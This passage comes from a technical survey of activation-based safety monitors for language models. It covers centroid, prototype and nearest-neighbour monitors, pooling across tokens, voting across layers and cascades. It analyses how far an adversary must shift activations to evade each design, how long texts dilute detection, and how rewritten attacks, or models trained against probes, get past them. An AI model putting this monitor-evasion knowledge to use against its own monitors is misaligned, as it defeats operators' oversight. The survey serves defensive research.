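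Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, show how to certify such a classifier, which means proving a lower bound on its radius at a given input. Take a correctly classified input z, one prototype p of the right class and one prototype q of a wrong class. By the same algebra as for two averages, z has to move at least

(‖z − q‖² − ‖z − p‖²) / (2‖p − q‖)

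before q is as close as p. To win, q has to beat every prototype of the right class, so the largest of these values over all p is a lower bound on the distance the adversary has to cover. The adversary can choose which q to aim for, so the certificate is the smallest of those bounds over all q. An exact radius takes more work, a small optimization problem for each q, but the certificate often turns out to be exact already.

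An older and simpler certificate is half the difference between the distances to the nearest wrong prototype and the nearest right one. It relies only on the triangle inequality, so it is valid for almost any distance measure, but it can be much too cautious. For the two averages in the shared example, it gives 1.41, while the true radius is 1.79. The gap is larger on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. For one existing prototype classifier, the older method could certify 34.4% of test images against changes of length 1.58 (with pixel values from 0 to 1), while Voráček and Hein computed the exact figure as 67.1%.

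They then trained their own prototypes to maximize the certified radius. The training objective caps how much of each example's radius counts, so a few examples can't gain a huge margin at the expense of the rest. With 400 prototypes per digit, the classifier labeled 97.3% of test images correctly, and its astuteness at 1.58 was 73.0%. The best neural network with a deterministic guarantee in their comparison reached 62.8%. Using every training image as a prototype, which is a nearest-neighbor classifier with k = 1, gave similar accuracy (96.9%) but an astuteness of only 47.3%.

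Distances between pixels work poorly for photographs, so for CIFAR-10, a set of small color photos of ten kinds of object, the researchers switched to a perceptual distance called LPIPS. It runs both images through AlexNet, an image-recognition network with fixed weights, rescales the activations at each position in several layers to a standard length, and measures the ordinary distance between the results. Earlier studies found that LPIPS matches human judgments of similarity better than pixel distances do. The prototype classifier got 80.3% of the photos right and had a certified accuracy of 40.5%. Its true astuteness is between that and 70.3%, the share it still classified correctly under an actual attack. A neural network trained to resist such attacks classified only 9.8% correctly under attack.

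Of the image results, this one is the closest to an activation monitor, because the prototypes and the guarantee are both defined in a network's activation space. The certificate formula would apply unchanged to prototypes in a language model. But the 40.5% depends on how AlexNet's activations for CIFAR-10 photos are arranged around one set of prototypes, and a language model's activations for harmful requests could be arranged quite differently. The radius is also meaningful for images because LPIPS tracks how different two images look to people. The method provides no similar link between a language model's activations and how much a text has changed.

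Even for images, the guarantee didn't cover small changes in the pixels. When an attack could change each pixel by up to 2/255 of its range, accuracy fell to 23%, and at 8/255 it fell to zero. A change too small to notice can still move the activations a long way unless the network's training limits this.

Only one study has tested several prototypes per class on language models, and it did not test robustness. Chrabąszcz and colleagues gave their monitor one benign class and 14 categories of harm, and it distinguished harmful from benign prompts in WildGuardMix with 81% to 85% accuracy. The two-class version's F1 scores imply an accuracy of at least 85% on every model, so the extra categories did not make the monitor more accurate.

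### Which centroid monitors inherit the linear probe's weakness

A monitor that compares distances to two averages fully shares the weakness of a linear monitor, whether it uses ordinary distance or Mahalanobis distance with a shared covariance. Latent prototype moderation has the same weakness at each layer. If training merges the class averages, even a refitted monitor of this kind can't separate the classes. Monitors with a covariance per class, a one-class boundary or several prototypes per class can still separate them, because they also respond to the shape of the classes. These points follow from the geometry and hold for any network. Whether these monitors have a usefully large radius on harmful text has to be tested, and the certified results so far come from digits and photographs.

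## Nearest-neighbor monitors: what theory proves and how they behave in practice

A nearest-neighbor monitor lets the k stored examples closest to a new activation vote on its label. In the version that Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri analyze, a harmful example counts as 1 and a benign one as 0, and the monitor flags the activation when

Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Yₖ ≥ k/2

where Y₁ is the label of the closest stored example, Y₂ the label of the next closest, and so on. The rule uses no class averages, so it can still separate classes whose averages coincide, as in the equal-averages example.

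In the shared example, the new harmful activation at (4, 3) is 1.00 from the harmful example at (4, 4) and 3.61 from the nearest benign one, at (2, 0), so a monitor with k = 1 flags it. By the triangle inequality, the radius is at least half the difference between these distances, or 1.30. The exact radius is 1.34, the distance from the new activation to the line x + 2y = 7, where points are equally far from (4, 4) and (2, 0). The shortest move to that line ends at (3.4, 1.8).

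The centroid monitor's radius at the same point was 1.79, so a nearest-neighbor monitor is not automatically harder to evade. A larger k doesn't help here either. With k = 3, every stored example votes except the farthest one. At (4, 3) the farthest is the benign example at (0, 0), so the two harmful examples form the majority. At (3, 3) the harmful example at (6, 0) is equally far away, and just beyond that point it loses its vote and the two benign examples form the majority. The radius is therefore 1.00, the same as for the simple linear probe.

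A linear probe has the same weights everywhere, so one direction lowers the score of every activation. A nearest-neighbor boundary consists of many flat pieces, so the shortest path across it can point in a different direction for each activation, but that path can still be short.

### Computing exact radii

With four stored examples, we can find the radius by drawing lines. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, worked out how to compute it for a bank of any size when k = 1. Take a flagged activation h and one benign example q from the bank. To pass as benign because of q, the activation has to move by some δ that brings it at least as close to q as to every harmful example p:

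‖h + δ − q‖² ≤ ‖h + δ − p‖² for every harmful p

The term ‖h + δ‖² appears on both sides and cancels, so every condition is linear in δ. Finding the shortest δ that meets these conditions is a convex quadratic program, which computers can solve in polynomial time. Solving one for each benign q and taking the shortest δ gives the exact radius. Computing the exact radius is NP-hard for common neural networks and for ensembles of decision trees, so no known method is efficient in every case.

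A lower bound on the exact radius can be computed without optimization by applying the certificate for several prototypes per class, with every stored example as a prototype. In the shared example, this bound is exact. On 100 correctly classified MNIST digits, it averaged 1.37, while the exact radius averaged 1.49. Each MNIST image has about 54,000 stored examples with other labels, and each of those examples has its own quadratic program. Bounds of this kind ruled out so many that only 2.5 programs per image had to be solved.

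Exact values also let us measure the error in weaker tests, which can overstate a classifier's robustness. One older method assumes that the shortest move that changes the classification leads straight toward a stored example of another class. With ten attempts per digit, it estimated the average MNIST radius at 1.76, which is 18% too high.

Exact calculation becomes impractical as k grows. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2019) shows that each possible set of k nearest neighbors has its own region, so the number of regions can grow roughly as n^k, where n is the number of examples in the bank. A bank of 100 examples has about 7 quadrillion possible sets of 13 neighbors, although many are not the nearest set for any point. Wang, Liu and colleagues also give a lower bound whose computation time doesn't depend on k, and a search that produces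 an upper bound. They tested both on a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 8s.

| k | Lower bound on average radius | Upper bound on average radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.27 | 2.49 |
| 3 | 2.23 | 3.09 |
| 5 | 2.20 | 3.42 |
| 9 | 2.18 | 3.79 |

The true average is between the two bounds. As k rises, the lower bound falls slightly and the upper bound rises a lot, so we can't tell from these measurements whether using more neighbors made the classifier more robust.

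Nearest-neighbor voting resisted attack much better than an ordinary neural network on the simplest images. When an adversary could change each MNIST pixel by up to a tenth of its range, the error rate was 27% for nearest-neighbor voting with k = 1 and 82% for the network. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the rates were 78% and 82%, and the nearest-neighbor classifier made far more mistakes on unaltered images (23% against 9%). Wang, Liu and colleagues expect nearest-neighbor voting to be too inaccurate to compete on more complex photographs.

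### With a fixed k, more data can shrink the radius

Let η(x) be the probability that an example at the point x is harmful. The labels at x are mixed if η(x) is strictly between 0 and 1. In a language model, this could happen because people disagree about whether a request is harmful, or because the activation leaves out information that would settle the question. For instance, a question about a software flaw could come from someone who wants to fix it or someone who wants to exploit it.

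Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri proved that wherever labels are mixed, the robustness radius of a nearest-neighbor classifier with a fixed k shrinks to zero as the bank grows. The theorem assumes that η is continuous near x and that the examples come from a distribution with a density, so exact duplicates have probability zero.

The proof starts with a ball of any small radius ε around x and fills it with many smaller balls that don't overlap. Once the bank is large enough, each small ball contains at least k stored examples, so the k nearest neighbors of its center are all inside it. The small balls share no examples, so their votes are independent. In each one, the k neighbors have some chance of all being harmful and some chance of all being benign, so with enough small balls, both outcomes almost certainly occur. The large ball then contains a point that the monitor flags and another that it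 passes, so whatever label x receives, a point with the opposite label is less than ε away.

The proof relies on unanimous votes, so it also works for thresholds other than one half and for votes that give closer neighbors more weight.

The radius can shrink very slowly, though, and k strongly affects how fast it shrinks. Suppose 10% of the examples around a harmful activation are benign. With k = 1, the monitor classifies one small ball in ten as benign, so 29 balls are enough for a 95% chance of at least one benign result. With k = 5, about 350 are needed. With k = 13, only about one ball in 10,000 has a benign majority, so about 30,000 are needed. A moderate k can therefore help a lot with a bank of realistic size, even though the radius has the same limit for every fixed k.

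A nearest-neighbor classifier can have this problem even when its accuracy is high. If the best possible classifier has an error rate of R, the accuracy of a nearest-neighbor classifier with k = 1 approaches 1 − 2R(1 − R) as the training set grows, which is 90.5% when R is 5%. If labels are at least slightly mixed everywhere, the same classifier's astuteness approaches zero at every positive radius.

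Nearest-neighbor classifiers do much better where labels are pure. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020), in *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, proved that if the two classes are more than 2r apart, even k = 1 approaches perfect astuteness at any radius below r as the training data grows. Separation doesn't guarantee this for every local method. Their counterexample is a histogram classifier, which divides the space into boxes and takes a vote within each box. On one-dimensional data with a gap of 0.25 between the classes, its astuteness at a radius of 0.1 stays at 80% however much data it has, because it assigns the whole empty gap to one class.

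How well a nearest-neighbor monitor resists evasion depends heavily on whether harmful and benign activations are separate. Both theorems are about distributions, but neither shows which kind a language model produces.

### How large k would have to be

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri also proved that, with mixed labels, the robustness of nearest-neighbor voting approaches that of the best possible classifier as the bank grows, provided k is at least of the order of √(dn log n), where d is the number of coordinates. The best possible classifier uses the true η to flag every point where harm is at least as likely as not.

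The proof starts from the fact that a vote estimates the share of harmful examples in the ball that just contains the k nearest neighbors. An adversary can choose the point, so the estimate has to be good in every possible ball at once. Balls in d dimensions have a VC dimension of d + 1, so for any d + 2 points, there is some way of splitting them into two groups that no ball can produce. This limit allows a single sample to represent all balls well. With high probability, the harmful examples inside a ball, as a fraction of the whole bank, differ from their expected fraction by no more than about √(d log n / n) for every ball simultaneously.

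The k neighbors make up a fraction k/n of the bank. For the sampling error to be too small to overturn a majority, k/n must be well above √(d log n / n), so k must be well above √(dn log n). The vote then agrees with the best classifier wherever the majority is clear. If the best classifier gives the same label throughout a ball of radius r, and the majority is clear everywhere in it, the monitor also gives that label throughout the ball.

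The theorem requires a very large k for language models. For a layer with 4,096 coordinates and a bank of 10,000 examples, the required k is about 19,400, ignoring the theorem's constants. That is nearly twice the number of examples in the bank. The bank must have more than roughly 44,000 examples before it exceeds the required k, and at that size almost every example votes on every activation, so every text gets the same verdict. For k to be a tenth of the bank, the bank would need about 6.4 million examples. Narrow majorities raise the required k further. If 60% of the examples in a region are harmful, which is 10 points above an even split, the theorem multiplies k by ten.

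Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri say that a k this large is impractical, and they leave open whether it is necessary. The theorem shows only that it is sufficient, and they have no result either way for values of k between a constant and this size.

Activations might not use all 4,096 dimensions. If they all lie in a flat 50-dimensional subspace, 50 can replace 4,096 in the formula, because moving an activation out of that subspace adds the same amount to its squared distance from every stored example and so leaves its neighbors unchanged. For 10,000 examples, the required k then falls to about 2,100, which is still a fifth of the bank. This substitution doesn't work for a curved surface, because a point off the surface can be close to examples from quite different parts of it. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri note that the negative result does extend to data on a curved surface of lower dimension, where the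 radius still shrinks to zero for a fixed k.

An operator can also reduce the dimension deliberately. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) describes a nearest-neighbor monitor, with a bank of about 65,000 examples, for detecting jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in material a model will read. For text on the Gemma 3 model, it keeps only the 64 directions, out of 2,560, in which the stored activations vary most. The formula then gives a k of about 6,800, a tenth of the bank, but the monitor uses 3. Reducing the dimension risks mixing labels that were pure in the full space, which happens if the discarded directions helped to distinguish harmful from benign texts.

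### Removing conflicting examples

The alternative to a large k is to remove mislabeled examples from the bank. Suppose the bank in the shared example also contains a point at (4, 1) mislabeled as benign. With k = 1, the radius at (4, 3) falls from 1.34 to 0.50, because the boundary now runs halfway between (4, 4) and (4, 1). Removing the mislabeled point restores the original radius.

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri's algorithm automates this kind of cleaning. It first keeps every stored example whose label matches a large majority of its neighbors, if every stored example within a distance r also has the same large majority around it. It then keeps as many of the remaining examples as it can without leaving two examples with opposite labels within r of each other. A new activation gets the label of the closest example that is left.

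The cleaning step uses many neighbors, but their number doesn't grow with the number of coordinates. With the settings from the paper's experiments, each check against a bank of 10,000 examples uses about 180 neighbors, and at least 95% of them have to agree.

If a new activation is within τ of a kept example from the right class, cleaning guarantees a radius of at least r/2 − τ. Every kept example of the other class is more than r from that example, and therefore more than r − τ from the new activation. The radius is at least half the difference between the activation's distances to the nearest kept example of each class, which gives the bound. The paper's theorem gives r − 2τ, which is twice as much. This cannot hold in general, because two kept examples of opposite classes can be just over r apart, and the boundary between them is then only about r/2 from each.

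The guarantee also depends on the number of coordinates, d, because it covers only dense regions, where a ball of radius τ contains a share of the n examples at least on the order of (d log n)/n. With 4,096 coordinates and 10,000 examples, that share is 3.8. No share can exceed 1, so the guarantee covers no activations in a bank of this size.

The experiments are consistent with this dependence on density. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri compared the cleaned bank with an ordinary one and with banks that also included altered examples from simulated attacks. They used three small datasets, none from a language model.

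| Dataset | Coordinates | Training examples | Result of cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two interlocking half-moons | 2 | 2,000 | Better at every attack size |
| Age of abalone (a shellfish) | 7 | 500 | Better at every attack size |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 784 | 2,000 | Slightly worse for small attacks, better for large ones |

These results are against an adversary with full knowledge of the classifier. The half-moons dataset has 1,000 examples per coordinate, while the digits dataset has fewer than three. A bank of 10,000 activations with 4,096 coordinates also has fewer than three, so it is more comparable to the digits.

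Even a perfect version of this algorithm might not be robust, because it would match the most accurate classifier, which may not be robust itself. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri give an example in which the more likely label switches back and forth over distances shorter than r. The most accurate classifier changes its label at every switch, so its astuteness at r is zero. A classifier that gives every point the same label has an astuteness of 50%.

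Yang and colleagues therefore aim for the highest possible astuteness instead. Their method, adversarial pruning, removes the fewest examples needed to leave those with opposite labels at least 2r apart. For two classes, an algorithm can find this set efficiently by linking every harmful example to each benign example closer than 2r, then finding the smallest set of examples whose removal breaks every link. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri proved that nearest-neighbor voting on the pruned bank approaches the highest possible astuteness as the data grows. In tests on several datasets, pruning consistently made nearest-neighbor classifiers and decision trees more robust.

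However, overall astuteness doesn't fully capture what a monitor's operator wants. If one harmful example is surrounded by benign ones, deleting it separates the two classes with the fewest removals. The monitor then passes similar texts, and small perturbations don't change that result. An operator who prunes a bank would therefore need to check which harmful examples are removed, since the ones closest to benign requests may be the hardest to catch by any other method.

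### kNNGuard

*kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026) introduces a monitor that needs no training. An operator collects 50 prompts to allow and 50 to reject, runs them through a language model and stores the activations. To cover a new subject, the operator replaces the examples.

Ronchetti's audit sets out the scoring rule in full. The monitor reads the activation of the prompt's last token at nine evenly spaced layers. At each layer, it rescales every coordinate by its average and spread in the bank. It then finds the 13 stored examples with the smallest cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. This distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for perpendicular ones. Each neighbor's vote has a weight of one divided by its distance, so the layer's score is

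s = Σ (yᵢ / dᵢ) / Σ (1 / dᵢ)

where dᵢ is the distance to neighbor i, and yᵢ is 1 if that neighbor is harmful and 0 if it is benign. The final activation score is a weighted average over the nine layers, with more weight on layers that separate the two classes in the bank more clearly. A second branch applies the same kind of vote to the output of a sentence encoder, a small separate model that represents a text's meaning as a vector. The full monitor combines the two branches.

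Weighting neighbors by inverse distance can change the result of a vote. If six harmful neighbors are at a distance of 0.5 and seven benign ones are at 0.7, the harmful ones have a total weight of 12 and the benign ones 10, so the score is 0.55 even though most neighbors are benign. Weighting can also cancel the benefit of a larger k. One neighbor at a distance of 0.01 has a weight of 100, while twelve at 0.7 have a combined weight of 17, so the closest neighbor decides the vote as if k were 1.

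The theory gives little assurance about kNNGuard's robustness. With 2,560 coordinates and 100 examples, the large-k theorem requires about 1,090 neighbors, more than the bank holds. The fixed-k theorem covers banks that grow without limit, so it doesn't directly apply to one that stays at 100. Computing the exact radius is also infeasible because kNNGuard combines 13 weighted votes at each of nine layers. Cosine distance alone would be manageable, since the boundary between two stored examples is still flat. How well kNNGuard resists an adversary therefore has to be tested experimentally.

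The published results cover ordinary accuracy. Mindgard, the security company that developed the monitor with Lancaster University, reports in *kNNGuard* (2026) an average F1 of 87.4% over six tasks. kNNGuard scored between 95% and 99% on the three tasks that involve keeping a coding or medical assistant on topic, so it averaged about 77% on the other three. Those are general safety, jailbreaks and prompt injection, the tasks closest to an activation monitor's purpose.

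The clearest advantage of nearest-neighbor monitors is that they are quick to update. Building the bank of 100 examples took eight seconds. A new example also has its full effect on nearby activations immediately, whereas it would barely move a class average in a centroid monitor. But with k = 13 and roughly equal distances, one new example cannot outvote twelve old ones, so the operator would need about seven examples of the new attack to be sure of a majority. With k = 1, a single example would decide how nearby activations are classified, even if it were mislabeled.

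A much larger bank doesn't remove the need to adjust the monitor for each setting. Azov and colleagues set SALLIE's thresholds to allow at most 0.1% false alarms on one collection of data and then tested the monitor on another. For text, the false alarm rate rose to 6% on Gemma 3 but only to 0.5% on Phi-3.5. The attacks it missed also depended on the model. On Gemma 3, it caught 99% of the image-based injections from one source and none of the 140 from another, while on Phi-3.5 it caught every injection from both.

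### The long-text audit

Ronchetti tested kNNGuard on Aegis 2.0, a public collection of harmful and harmless texts, using two language models with about 4 billion parameters each. The examples in the bank were at most 256 tokens long. The table gives the AUROC of the activation branch alone.

| Model | Up to 256 tokens | 257–1,000 tokens | More than 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.777 | 0.736 | 0.587 |
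| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.706 | 0.628 | 0.521 |
| Average | 0.742 | 0.682 | 0.554 |

Ronchetti attributes the drop mainly to a difference in length between the short texts in the bank and the longer texts being classified. The last token's activation changes systematically as a text gets longer, because it combines information from more tokens. Long texts therefore fall in a part of activation space where the bank has no examples, and their nearest neighbors are a poor guide to whether they are harmful. Rescaling makes this worse because it uses the averages and spreads of short texts.

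The direct measurements of this shift come from a different task, detecting answers that a source document doesn't support. On Qwen, the cosine similarity between the average benign activation and the average benign example in the bank was 0.84 for short texts and 0.26 for long ones. The average distance to the 13 nearest neighbors rose from 0.71 to 0.87, so even the closest examples were nearly perpendicular to the new activation. Length may not be the only cause, since all the short examples in that bank came from one dataset and the tests included several others.

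The sentence encoder performed much better on long harmful texts, with an average AUROC of 0.785. It reads only the first 256 tokens, so it always compared texts of similar length, and in this collection the signs of harm ran through the whole text. The texts therefore contained the information needed to recognize harm, but the activation branch failed to use it.

The audit's other explanation is dilution. A single activation at the end of a long text represents everything before it, so one harmful passage may change it only slightly. Ronchetti tried fixes for both problems without retraining anything.

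| Method | AUROC of the activation branch on long texts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of short examples | 0.554 | 0.501–0.601 |
| One bank with short and long examples | 0.672 | 0.622–0.720 |
| Separate banks for short and longer texts | 0.722 | 0.673–0.765 |
| Separate banks, with a score at every 256th token | 0.828 | 0.790–0.861 |

Separate banks also leave the scores of short texts unchanged. Mixing lengths in a single bank slightly lowered the full monitor's AUROC on short texts, from 0.810 to 0.791 on Qwen and from 0.746 to 0.700 on Gemma.

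The repairs did not work on every task. For detecting unsupported answers in long texts, separate banks raised the activation branch's AUROC only from 0.556 to 0.607. Scoring every 256th token lowered it to 0.562, because the answer comes at the end of the text, after most of the extra activations.

The drop in performance on long texts is ordinary distribution shift, because nobody chose or altered the texts to evade kNNGuard. The audit therefore provides no evidence about how far an adversary would have to move an activation. A monitor that ranks long texts well after the repairs could still have a small robustness radius.

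Linear probes can be sensitive to length too. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied linear probes that check whether an AI agent has just read planted instructions. On the usual test for such probes, a classifier that used only text lengths and the position in the conversation reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. Probes trained on the usual data often raised an alarm at the same point in a conversation even when it contained no injection. Adding harmless examples that matched the attacks in position and format cut these false alarms from 59% to 17% with the same type of classifier, in applications that the probe had seen during training. As with the second reference bank, the remedy was to add examples that resemble the texts the monitor will be used on. Neither Ronchetti nor Kale and Vishwanath tested an adversary who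 adapts to the monitor.

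## Combining scores across tokens, layers and monitors

The decision rules described so far apply to a single activation, but a network computes one for every token at every layer. Two monitors with the same weights can differ in robustness if they combine the resulting scores into a decision differently.

### Pooling formulas

Let s₁, …, sₙ be a linear probe's scores for the n tokens of a text. Mean pooling averages them:

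S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Maximum pooling keeps only the highest:

S = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

A moving average is a compromise between the two. It updates a running value e at each token,

eⱼ = α sⱼ + (1 − α) eⱼ₋₁, with e₀ = 0

and the text's score is the highest value that e reaches. Both Cunningham and colleagues and Kramár and colleagues set α to 0.5, so tokens more than a few places back hardly count.

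Attention pooling learns which tokens deserve weight:

S = Σ exp(q · hⱼ) (v · hⱼ) / Σ exp(q · hⱼ)

The vector v scores each activation, as w does in a linear probe, and a second learned vector q determines how much that score counts.

Suppose three adjacent tokens in a 100-token text score 10 and the rest score 0. The mean is 0.3 and the maximum is 10. The moving average rises to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75 over those three tokens. For attention pooling, if q · h is 4 at the three high-scoring tokens and 0 elsewhere, each of them gets about 55 times the weight of each zero-scoring token. The table also shows the results for the same three tokens in a much longer text.

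| Pooling | Score with 100 tokens | Score with 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.3 | 0.003 |
| Maximum | 10 | 10 |
| Moving average | 8.75 | 8.75 |
| Attention | 6.3 | 0.16 |

Attention pooling delays dilution but doesn't prevent it, because 9,997 small weights add up to far more than three large ones.

Pooling also affects how far an adversary has to move the activations. Take the 100-token text, let w have length 1, and put each threshold at half the text's score, so 0.15 for the mean and 5 for the maximum. The cheapest way to get under the mean's threshold lowers every token's score by 0.15. Treating all 100 changes as one long vector, its length is 1.5. Getting under the maximum's threshold means lowering three scores by 5 each, a change of length 8.7. The weights are identical, but the radius is almost six times as large. (This assumes that an adversary can move each activation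 separately. In a real text, changing one word affects the activations of all the tokens after it.)

### What the maximum costs on long texts

A maximum gives every token a chance to raise a false alarm. If each benign token independently has a probability p of scoring above the threshold, a benign text of n tokens triggers the monitor with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each benign token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1% for 100 tokens, 10% for 1,000 and 63% for 10,000. The long benign prompts in the Gemini study average more than 900,000 tokens. A 1% false alarm rate on those prompts would require a per-token rate of about 1 in 90 million.

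Neighboring tokens tend to have similar scores, so false alarms increase more slowly with text length than they would if token scores were independent. A fairly small increase in the threshold can also offset them if very high benign scores are rare. If benign scores were normally distributed, going from 100 tokens to 900,000 would raise the threshold from 3.7 to 5.6 standard deviations above the mean. But an operator who sets the threshold on short texts doesn't make this adjustment. Raising the threshold also makes the monitor miss harmful tokens that score between the old and new values.

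Taking the maximum score also works better for some targets than for others. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognize conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm. Mean pooling, attention pooling and a version that weights tokens by their own scores did best, while the maximum was less consistent. The researchers say this is because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation rather than a few words.

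A probe fitted for one kind of pooling may not work with another. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted probes to the last token, then applied them to every token and kept the maximum score. This lowered AUROC in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10. The study did not fit any probes to all the tokens, so this is evidence only against switching the pooling method after training.

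*RL-Obfuscation* (Gupta and Jenner, 2025) found that mean-pooled linear probes lost much of their recall at a 1% false positive rate when models were trained to evade them. Attention probes largely kept their recall, as did maximum-pooled linear probes in two of three models.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. False alarms are hard to avoid because these requests look a lot like ordinary security work. The researchers trained the probes on 3,175 examples, none of them long, and chose thresholds on a validation set of short attacks and everyday benign prompts. They deliberately made the test set different. Its everyday prompts were all about coding, unlike those in the validation set, and it also included harmless security questions, conversations that turn malicious over several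 turns, known jailbreaks, and prompts padded with code to as many as a million tokens.

The study introduced two designs for long texts. MultiMax has several scoring vectors, called heads, and adds up each head's maximum over tokens. The rolling attention probe computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens, then takes the maximum over windows. Both designs, like the study's ordinary attention probe, first pass each activation through a small neural network, so a comparison with the linear probes mixes the effects of pooling and nonlinearity.

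The table gives error rates in percent. "Rewritten attacks" are the requests recast as stories, which the study uses for adaptive red teaming. The last column averages all the test errors, using the study's weights of 50 for a false alarm on everyday traffic, 5 for a missed attack and 2 for a false alarm on a harmless security question.

| Monitor | Long benign prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Weighted error |
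|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 0.5 | 99.1 | 47.6 | 6.18 |
| Linear, moving average | 13.6 | 1.7 | 14.2 | 8.63 |
| Attention | 0.0 | 87.9 | 43.4 | 3.53 |
| Attention, also trained on long texts | 1.2 | 1.3 | 35.5 | 2.38 |
| MultiMax | 7.8 | 0.4 | 44.8 | 5.35 |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 82.1 | 0.0 | 38.5 | 38.14 |
| Rolling attention | 1.2 | 3.0 | 42.5 | 2.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0.7 | 6.1 | 20.7 | 2.04 |

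Comparing the two linear rows best shows the effect of pooling, because both probes learn their weights from averaged activations. Replacing the mean with a moving average cut the share of long attacks missed from 99.1% to 1.7%, but raised the false alarm rate on long benign prompts from 0.5% to 13.6%. The moving average also flagged 75% of the harmless conversations about security. Attention pooling failed on long attacks, as expected from the dilution arithmetic, and MultiMax with 20 heads flagged most long benign prompts.

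Rolling attention avoided both problems without long training texts. Adding long texts to the training data worked about as well for the ordinary attention probe but made training 22 times as expensive. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, searched about 2,500 designs and independently found one similar to MultiMax. Its best design had a weighted error of 2.53.

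These methods did little against the rewritten attacks. Rolling attention missed 42.5% of them, compared with 47.6% for the plain mean-pooled probe. The moving average missed only 14.2%, but a monitor that flags more of everything will also flag more attacks. One MultiMax variant, for example, missed only 3.9% of the rewritten attacks but flagged 44% of the long benign prompts. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and they cite work arguing that a significant reduction may be impossible. The test was also not especially severe, because each rewrite was a single attempt. The figures therefore don't measure how often someone who keeps trying would succeed.

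The ranking also depends on how heavily missed attacks are weighted. When a missed attack counted as 1 instead of 5, rolling attention beat Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a weighted error of 0.88 against 1.32. At the stricter thresholds that this weighting favors, rolling attention missed 70% of the rewritten attacks.

### Reading several layers

A probe can also join the activations from several layers into one long vector. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, did this with every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 and tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers. With a threshold that flagged 0.1% of ordinary conversations, roughly 1.4% of attacks succeeded. Probes that read fewer layers did worse. The attackers had produced these exchanges beforehand, so the test measures accuracy on old attacks.

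A monitor can also combine layers by voting. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) does this with AEGIS, which detects instructions planted in documents. At each layer, AEGIS scores activations along the same direction as a centroid monitor with a shared covariance, except that the covariance comes from the instructions alone. It raises an alarm when at least Γ of L layers flag the text.

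If each layer has a false alarm rate of β and the layers err independently, the combined rate is at most

exp(−2L(Γ/L − β)²)

for Γ/L above β. With seven layers, a quorum of four and β at 10%, the bound is 4.5% and the exact rate is 0.27%. But each layer computes its activation from the one before, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. If all seven always erred together, the combined rate would still be 10%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is optimistic.

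The paper also derives a robustness radius for the vote. If an adversary adds the same change to every layer's activation, the change must be at least as long as the Γ-th smallest of the layers' radii to turn a benign text into a false alarm. This value is generally only a lower bound, although the paper calls it exact, because one change has to flip Γ layers at once. For example, if two layers have perpendicular directions and a radius of 1 each, flipping both takes a change of length 1.41 rather than 1.

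A high quorum helps remove false alarms, but it can also make evasion easier. Suppose all seven layers flag a harmful text. An adversary has to flip four of them to defeat a quorum of four, but only two to defeat a quorum of six. If only four layers flagged the text to begin with, flipping the weakest one defeats a quorum of four.

On Qwen3-4B, AEGIS missed at most 0.2% of attacks of each of eight types, with a false alarm rate of 2.9%. (The paper's text gives 0.29%, but its accuracy figures are consistent with 2.9%.) Two of the eight types were also in the training data, and the attacks used standard settings and were not adapted to AEGIS.

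Adding layers to a monitor helps only if the probes on those layers detect harmful prompts. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a probe on a middle layer separated harmful from benign prompts with an AUROC of 0.933. A probe on an early layer reached only 0.643, but it separated two collections of harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.866, so it was mostly detecting topics.

### Cascades

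A cascade runs a cheap monitor on every input and an expensive one on selected inputs. In Kramár and colleagues' version, the probe has two thresholds. The system passes prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini. The best combination with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a slightly lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The paper reports the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. Most of the error bars overlap, so the cost saving is much better established than the reduction in error.

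A cascade of a probe and a language model can outperform the better of the two because they make different mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues found this even when the language model was weaker than the probe. Their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false positive rate, which is too few for a monitor that works alone. A first stage can allow far more false alarms because they lead to extra computation rather than refusals.

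Cunningham and colleagues, in their 2025 study, give the cost of a two-stage system as

C = C₁ + f C₂

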